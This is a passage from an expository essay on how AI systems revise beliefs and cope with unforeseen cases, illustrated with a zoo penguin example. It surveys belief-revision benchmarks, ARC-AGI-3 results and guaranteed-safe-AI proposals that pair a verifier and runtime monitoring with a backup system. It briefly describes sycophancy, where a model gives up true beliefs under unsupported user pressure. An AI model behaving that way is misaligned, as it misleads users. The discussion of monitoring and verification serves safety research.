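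Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), who introduce the problem with Tweety and the penguin, tested about 30 language models on a set of questions called Belief-R. Each question starts with two sentences, such as:

- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
- She has an essay to finish.

It follows that she will study late in the library, and most of the larger models got this right. The researchers then added a third sentence. In some questions, it was something like "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", which leads most people to conclude that she may or may not study late, because the library might be closed. In other questions, it only gave another reason for her to study late, such as having textbooks to read, so the original conclusion should still hold.

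Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on questions where it should change its conclusion and its accuracy on questions where it should keep it. The best models, which included GPT-4 Turbo, scored about 50%. A program that never changed its conclusion would also score 50%, with 0% on the first set of questions and 100% on the second. Models that were better at changing their conclusions were usually worse at keeping them. Prompting the models to reason step by step made little difference.

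But Belief-R also tests whether a model interprets sentences as most people do. In classical logic, the third sentence never cancels the conclusion, since adding a premise can't remove a consequence. Models are even asked what "necessarily" follows. Belief-R counts an answer as correct if at least four out of five people chose it, so a model can lose marks for reading the sentences more literally than people do. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

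*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by making small changes to logic problems. A model first decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a list of premises. Dhanda then adds or removes one premise and asks again. For example, if the premises are "Tweety is a bird" and "every bird flies", the model should judge "Tweety flies" true. If Dhanda then removes "Tweety is a bird", the answer should change to uncertain.

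Dhanda measured two kinds of mistake. Inertia is the share of cases in which a model keeps its old answer when it should change it, counting only cases where the old answer had been right. Over-flip is the share in which it changes a correct answer after an irrelevant edit.

| Model | Problems | Right before the change | Right after the change | Inertia | Over-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
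| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% |

Qwen3-1.7B always changed its answer correctly when a new premise supported the statement, but never when a supporting premise was removed or a new premise counted against the statement. In both of these failing cases, the model has to detect that a conclusion has lost its support, which a truth maintenance system does using its records. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" to everything after the change, so its 40% score does not reflect revision.

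These numbers are too small to support much of a comparison. Qwen3-4B went from 13 correct answers to 9, and Phi-4-mini went from 19 to 17. All four models are very small by current standards, and Dhanda made them answer without any written reasoning. The results show that a model can solve a logic problem and still fail to update its answer, but not whether the leading models of 2026 have the same weakness.

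### Evidence and pressure

A model that changes its answer whenever someone objects would do well on a test that contains only justified corrections, but it would also abandon true beliefs whenever a user contradicted them. This failure differs from inertia, and researchers often call it sycophancy.

To test whether a model changes its answers because of evidence, one has to measure how often it changes them when given good evidence and how often when given none. Suppose a keeper tells three models that Tweety doesn't fly and shows them a week of observations. A visitor tells them that Rob, a robin, doesn't fly, but gives no reason. The first model accepts 90% of corrections like the keeper's and 90% of those like the visitor's. The second accepts 10% of each. The third accepts 90% of those like the keeper's and 10% of those like the visitor's. A test with only the keeper's kind of correction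 can't distinguish the first model from the third, and a test with only the visitor's kind can't distinguish the second from the third.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) used a measure of this kind, but to study how well models track a user's beliefs rather than how models revise their own. The dataset has 2,400 series of conversations, each 10 to 50 sessions long, in which a user's views on subjects such as health and politics develop over time. In some sessions the user learns something new, while in others the conversation puts some pressure on the user's views but contains no new evidence. After each session, the model estimates what the user believes.

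The evidence sensitivity index is the share of evidence sessions in which the model substantially changes its estimate, minus the share of sessions without evidence in which it does so. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o scored 0.42 and the smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, scored 0.19. All seven models, which date from 2024, responded more to evidence than to pressure, though by very different amounts.

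Myakala and colleagues also report a trade-off between following real changes in a user's beliefs and resisting drift, or change without evidence. GPT-4o was best at following changes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at resisting drift. The drift score has a problem, however. It equals 1 minus the average similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's actual belief, so if the user's belief stays the same, as it should in these sessions, every model gets a perfect score of 1.

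The reported drift scores are between 0.57 and 0.81, so if the researchers used the formula as written, some users' beliefs must have changed in these sessions. In that case, a model lost points for following the change correctly. This could produce a trade-off even if the models had no real difficulty doing both. The users' messages were also written in advance, so the scores can't show that a model pushed anyone towards a new opinion, as Myakala and colleagues suggest.

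Cochinescu's program for managing a small model's beliefs gives a more direct measure of how a system handles corrections, because it was tested on both true and false ones. For beliefs the program already held, it accepted true corrections about three times as often as false ones. The program accepts anything it is told about facts on which it holds no belief. With those corrections included, it accepted 87.5% of all true corrections and 42% of all false ones.

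The program also accepts any correction to a belief it holds with low confidence, even if its own documents contradict the correction. A visitor who insisted that Rob can't fly could therefore overwrite a weakly held belief that he can, although the zoo's records showed the visitor was wrong.

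## How the two kinds of system compare on unforeseen cases

One score can't describe how well a system copes with unforeseen cases, because a system may do well in one respect and badly in another. It helps to ask five separate questions:

- Does the system give a sensible answer?
- Does it detect that the case is unfamiliar?
- How many other answers does an error affect?
- Can someone find the cause and repair it?
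- Can anyone guarantee anything about its behaviour in advance?

The zoo's original program does badly on the first two. It gives Tweety a roof he doesn't need and treats him as an ordinary bird. The error also makes the budget wrong. But a keeper can trace the error to the rule "every bird flies" in a few minutes, and the zoo can prove in advance that every animal entered as a bird will get a roof. A network trained on photographs might answer correctly about Tweety and still leave the zoo unable to trace its mistakes about other birds.

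### Changing the rules after training

Researchers can test a system on unforeseen cases by letting it learn an environment and then changing how that environment works. In 2019 DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a programme called SAIL-ON to develop AI systems that cope with such changes, known as open-world novelty.

Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, compared an agent that has an explicit world model with two purely neural ones. Each agent learned to reach a goal in a small world of 8 × 8 squares. The researchers then made one of three changes:

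- A door that used to open with a yellow key now opens only with a blue one.
- Lava that used to destroy the agent becomes harmless, which opens a shorter route.
- Lava that used to be harmless now destroys the agent, which closes the shorter route.

The agents had no information about the changes in advance and could discover them only by acting.

WorldCloner, the agent with the explicit model, uses a neural network called the policy to choose actions and a set of rules to predict what each action will do. It learns these rules from experience. If it tries to step forward from a square and succeeds, it adds a rule for that square. If the same thing happens at another square, it widens the rule to cover the squares in between. If it then hits a wall inside that range, it splits the range and adds a separate rule for the wall.

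Once trained, WorldCloner stops learning until its predictions fail repeatedly, for example when the same rule fails twice in a row. Suppose the lock has changed and the yellow key no longer opens the door. WorldCloner deletes the rule that it does and uses the remaining rules to simulate experience. It then trains its policy on a mixture of 60% real and 40% simulated experience. The yellow key never works in the simulations, so the policy learns to try other things, and the agent eventually finds the blue key. The agent therefore relies mainly on its policy before a change and more on its rules afterwards (*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, 2025).

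One of the neural agents used PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, and had no world model. The other, DreamerV2, learned a neural world model and trained its policy entirely on that model's simulations. All three agents did about equally well before the changes. The table shows how many steps each took in the changed environment to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

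| Change | PPO (no world model) | DreamerV2 (neural world model) | WorldCloner (explicit rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different key | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes harmful | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

The fairest comparison is between WorldCloner and PPO, because WorldCloner's own policy uses PPO. Adding the rules reduced the number of steps needed to adapt by 40% to 56%. DreamerV2 needed only a little over half as many steps as WorldCloner to adapt to the different key, and about the same number when lava became harmful. However, it needed more than 200 times as many policy updates in both cases, so it used much more computation. Results varied a lot between runs, and three runs are too few to settle small differences.

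DreamerV2 failed on the harmless lava because its world model still predicted that lava was deadly. Its policy learned only from those predictions, so it kept avoiding the lava and never got the evidence that would have corrected the model, even after 2.5 million steps. The other two agents discovered the change only because their behaviour varied slightly, and they took more than 25,000 steps to react. An explicit rule could cause the same problem if following it kept the system from encountering exceptions.

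WorldCloner can correct a rule after a single observation, but it needed up to a million steps to adapt. Most of those steps probably went into finding a new solution and retraining the neural policy. In an empty grid, the rule model on its own reached nearly perfect predictions after about 2,000 steps.

The rule model also had an advantage over the zoo's program because its environment gave it the categories it needed, including the type, colour and position of each object and whether a door was locked. Without information about colour, it could not have told the two keys apart and could have learned only that keys sometimes open the door.

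### Confidence far from the training data

WorldCloner detects a change when a prediction fails, but the zoo wants a warning before it pays for Tweety's roof. A classifier could give that warning by being less confident about inputs unlike its training data.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this result for a common class of networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score for each class changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line.

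Now take an input *x* and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor *α*. The scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are only finitely many. From then on, each class's score rises or falls at a constant rate. Unless two classes are tied for the highest rate, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit. The network converts its scores into confidence by the formula

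confidence in class *k* = exp(*fₖ*) / Σ exp(*fᵣ*),

where *fₖ* is the score for class *k* and the sum covers all the classes. As the gap grows, the confidence in the top class approaches 100%. The theorem covers almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical rates of change in any region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition.

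Suppose the zoo's network predicts from a bird's measurements whether it flies, and that for a bird whose measurements are all *α* times Rob's, it scores "flies" 0.5*α* higher than "does not fly". Its training data may include no bird larger than Rob, yet the network is 73% confident that a bird twice his size flies, 99.3% confident for one ten times his size, and 99.995% confident for one twenty times his size.

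After rescaling, the confidence still approaches 100% for large enough inputs. Some learned systems, such as radial basis function networks, don't have this problem. In these networks, each training example influences the scores less as the input moves away from it. Far from all the examples, the scores are nearly equal, so a network with two classes gives each about 50%.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to image classifiers, because it requires inputs that can grow indefinitely and pixels have a maximum brightness. For these classifiers, Hein and colleagues proposed making half of the training images random noise and training the network to give every class equal confidence on them. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the input that makes the network most confident, and trains on that instead. This greatly reduced the network's confidence on noise and on images from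 unrelated datasets, with similar accuracy on the original task.

However, a photograph of a penguin looks much more like one of a robin than like random noise, so a network could be rightly unsure about noise and still be confident that Tweety flies. The zoo's original program has no measure of confidence, so it treats "Tweety flies" and "Rob flies" as equally certain. De Kleer and Williams's "unknown" mode let a symbolic program recognise an unlisted fault, but only after measurements had ruled out the listed ones.

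### Unfamiliar games

Leading AI models have recently become much better at adapting to unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a model into simple turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, but the best AI model scored only 0.37% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

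The scoring partly explains why this number was so low. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 1%, even though it solves the level.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can remember. In one early test, people wrote a harness specifically for a game they knew. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. The knowledge they had built into the harness didn't help with the second game, much as MYCIN's rules for blood infections failed for cholera.

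Later models did far better without special preparation. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in September with the Standard harness, which lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize verified both scores, which were records. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

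The difference between the two harnesses suggests that memory matters a lot. OpenAI had found the same with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, Sol solved all six levels, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A system that doesn't keep its reasons for rejecting an idea may have to test it again, which is one reason truth maintenance systems record them.

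These scores count against any sweeping claim that neural networks can't handle situations unlike their training data, such as Belle and Marcus's claim that networks have no inherent mechanism for dealing with them. But it is hard to know how unfamiliar the games were. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so the model may have practised on similar puzzles.

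Witness, a private test made up of puzzle games, gives some support to this suspicion. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

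ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model adapts to new tasks, not whether its beliefs are consistent. A model could learn a game's rules quickly and still make the edited models' mistake of naming the wrong head of state after someone corrects a person's citizenship. The games are also closed and deterministic, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's warning that they don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. A player can usually try an action to see what happens, but a zoo that left the roof off to test whether Rob needs one might lose him.

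### World models that language models write

Astra's results also make it harder to separate learned systems from symbolic ones. During the games, it built compact symbolic world models that expressed the game's mechanics as logical rules, and it invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. Opus 5 had already translated some tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Measuring how much this contributed to their scores would require comparing each model with a version that couldn't write such rules down.

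Researchers can also ask a language model to write its world model as a program. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggest using probabilistic programs, which calculate how likely each outcome is. People can read such a program and compare its predictions with what happens, even if they can't understand the network that wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be making the predictions accurate.

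At the zoo, the program might begin with the rule that a bird flies with a probability of 99%. The keeper reports that Tweety, a stout black-and-white bird who spends all day in the pool, does not fly. A language model trained on text about penguins could suggest the category "penguin" and write a separate rule for it. The zoo could then run the new program on its old records to check that it still predicts that Rob flies. AGM revision can't add a category like this, because it only chooses among sentences in its existing language.

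The language model might suggest "black-and-white bird" instead. If the zoo has no magpies, both categories fit its records equally well, and the mistake will appear only when a magpie arrives.

Someone who finds a mistake in the program can correct it there, much as they would in a knowledge base. But the correction does not change the language model's weights, so the model may repeat the mistake when it next rewrites the program.

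### Guarding an AI with a verified world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose making AI systems safe with three components: a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, an explicit world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a verifier. The verifier must prove that the AI's actions will meet the specification according to the world model, or put a limit on the probability that they won't. The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands.

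Some argue that testing alone can't give strong guarantees, because the world may later differ from the test conditions. For example, a self-driving car might travel a million miles without a problem, but human drivers might then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

A proof has a similar weakness, because it covers only what the world model represents. Suppose the zoo uses a network to plan its enclosures, with the specification that no bird may get out. The world model assumes that birds leave only by flying and that a net stops anything that flies. The network proposes a netted enclosure for Tweety with a gap under the fence. Because the model leaves out walking, the verifier can prove without any logical error that no bird can get out, but Tweety then walks out through the gap.

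Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem and require the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. Where possible, the model should also be conservative, allowing for more outcomes than will occur. The zoo's model could assume that a bird can get through any opening wider than its body. This would rule out the gap even if nobody knew how penguins move, but it would also rule out some harmless openings. Someone would still have to realise that openings matter.

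They also suggest checking a plan against a set of models instead of just one. This is particularly useful for human behaviour, which no readable model is likely to predict accurately. The verifier can check that the plan is safe for each of a range of things a person might do. The zoo could similarly use one model in which birds only fly, another in which they also walk, and a third in which they dig. However, a set of models doesn't help with a case that all of them leave out.

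The guarantee can take some account of the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With an *ε* of one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving the AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Finding *ε* is difficult. The zoo could count how often its model has failed, but that count is a good guide only if the future resembles the past, which is the assumption Dalrymple and colleagues criticise in testing.

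Another safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs and have a simpler backup system take over if the world model's predictions turn out to be wrong. Shutting the AI down isn't always enough. For example, a self-driving car still needs something to bring it safely to a stop. WorldCloner's check for failed predictions is a basic form of such monitoring. Monitoring can catch errors nobody anticipated, but only if they affect something it observes, and it may catch them too late. If the zoo counts its birds once an hour, Tweety could be missing for almost an hour before anyone knows.

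Dalrymple and colleagues argue, against critics who think the world is too complex to model, that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world. In an explicit model, these assumptions are at least written down, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model accurate enough for an AI to use may still be too complicated for people to check, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may involve this trade-off.

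### People in the world model

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a model of the physical world isn't enough to guard an AI, because many of AI's harmful effects are social. A physical model could predict that a robot is about to drop something, but not that a chatbot's answer will put its user in a dangerous state of mind. The model must therefore include how people think and behave.

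Worden considers this a daunting research problem. Physical theories usually have clear limits and make precise predictions within them. Newton's laws, for example, work well at speeds far below that of light. Theories in psychology, economics and history have vaguer limits, and some imply that human behaviour is unpredictable. A model built from them would have to allow for a wide range of outcomes, so the guard would block more actions. Worden advises builders not to let anything happen that they don't understand.

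This policy would avoid many mistakes in unfamiliar cases by refusing to act. At the zoo, though, people could make almost any plan go wrong. For example, a visitor might prop open the door of Tweety's enclosure to take a photograph. A guard that allowed for everything a visitor might do would reject every enclosure with a door. To approve any plan, the zoo has to decide which behaviour is too unlikely to consider, and some of those decisions may be wrong.

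Worden also argues that the world model can't be a neural network, because nobody can prove useful general facts about a large network. He compares such a network to a calculator that looks up every multiplication in a huge table of unknown origin. The calculator might pass 120 tests and fail the next one. He is right about testing, but his claim about proofs is too strong. Hein and colleagues proved a general fact about a whole class of networks, although it was an unfavourable one. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe methods for proving that a particular network meets a specification. These proofs typically cover the network's outputs for a given range of inputs. Proving that an output will have safe effects still requires a model of the world.

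### Combining rules and networks

The following table compares a knowledge base of explicit rules with a network that has learned from data.

| Question | Explicit rules | Learned network |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give a sensible answer? | If its categories capture the relevant difference | Often, especially if the case resembles its training data |
| Does it detect that the case is unfamiliar? | If a prediction fails, or if the designer added an "unknown" option | Unreliably, and some networks are most confident far from their data |
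| How many other answers does an error affect? | Everything derived from it, which dependency records can list | Answers that rely on the same weights, which are hard to identify |
| Can someone repair the cause? | Usually, although a missing category requires new vocabulary | Training can change the answer but may damage others |
| Can anyone guarantee its behaviour? | Yes, as far as the rules describe the world correctly | Only in limited ways, mostly about inputs and outputs |

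Explicit rules and learned networks have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them, but the result depends on how the designer combines them. Belle and Marcus describe one approach, which penalises a network during training for answers that break the rules. The zoo could penalise its network for predicting that a penguin flies. But the penalty only discourages such answers, so the trained network may still give them. The network may also learn something the designer didn't intend.

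Another approach keeps the rules in a separate layer that controls the network, as in some robots. The system then always follows the rules, even when they are wrong. Given the rule "every bird flies", it would still build a roof on Tweety's cage even if Tweety cannot fly.

WorldCloner uses its rules to generate training data for the network. This helped the agent adapt faster, but when Balloch and colleagues increased the proportion of simulated experience above 40%, it no longer recovered its full performance, probably because the simulations reproduced mistakes in the rules and there was too little real experience to correct them.

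The zoo could instead run its rules and its network separately and ask a keeper whenever the two disagree. For Tweety, the rules would predict that he flies, the network might predict that he doesn't, and the keeper could check before anyone ordered the roof. This requires the network to learn from observations of real birds, not from the zoo's own labels.
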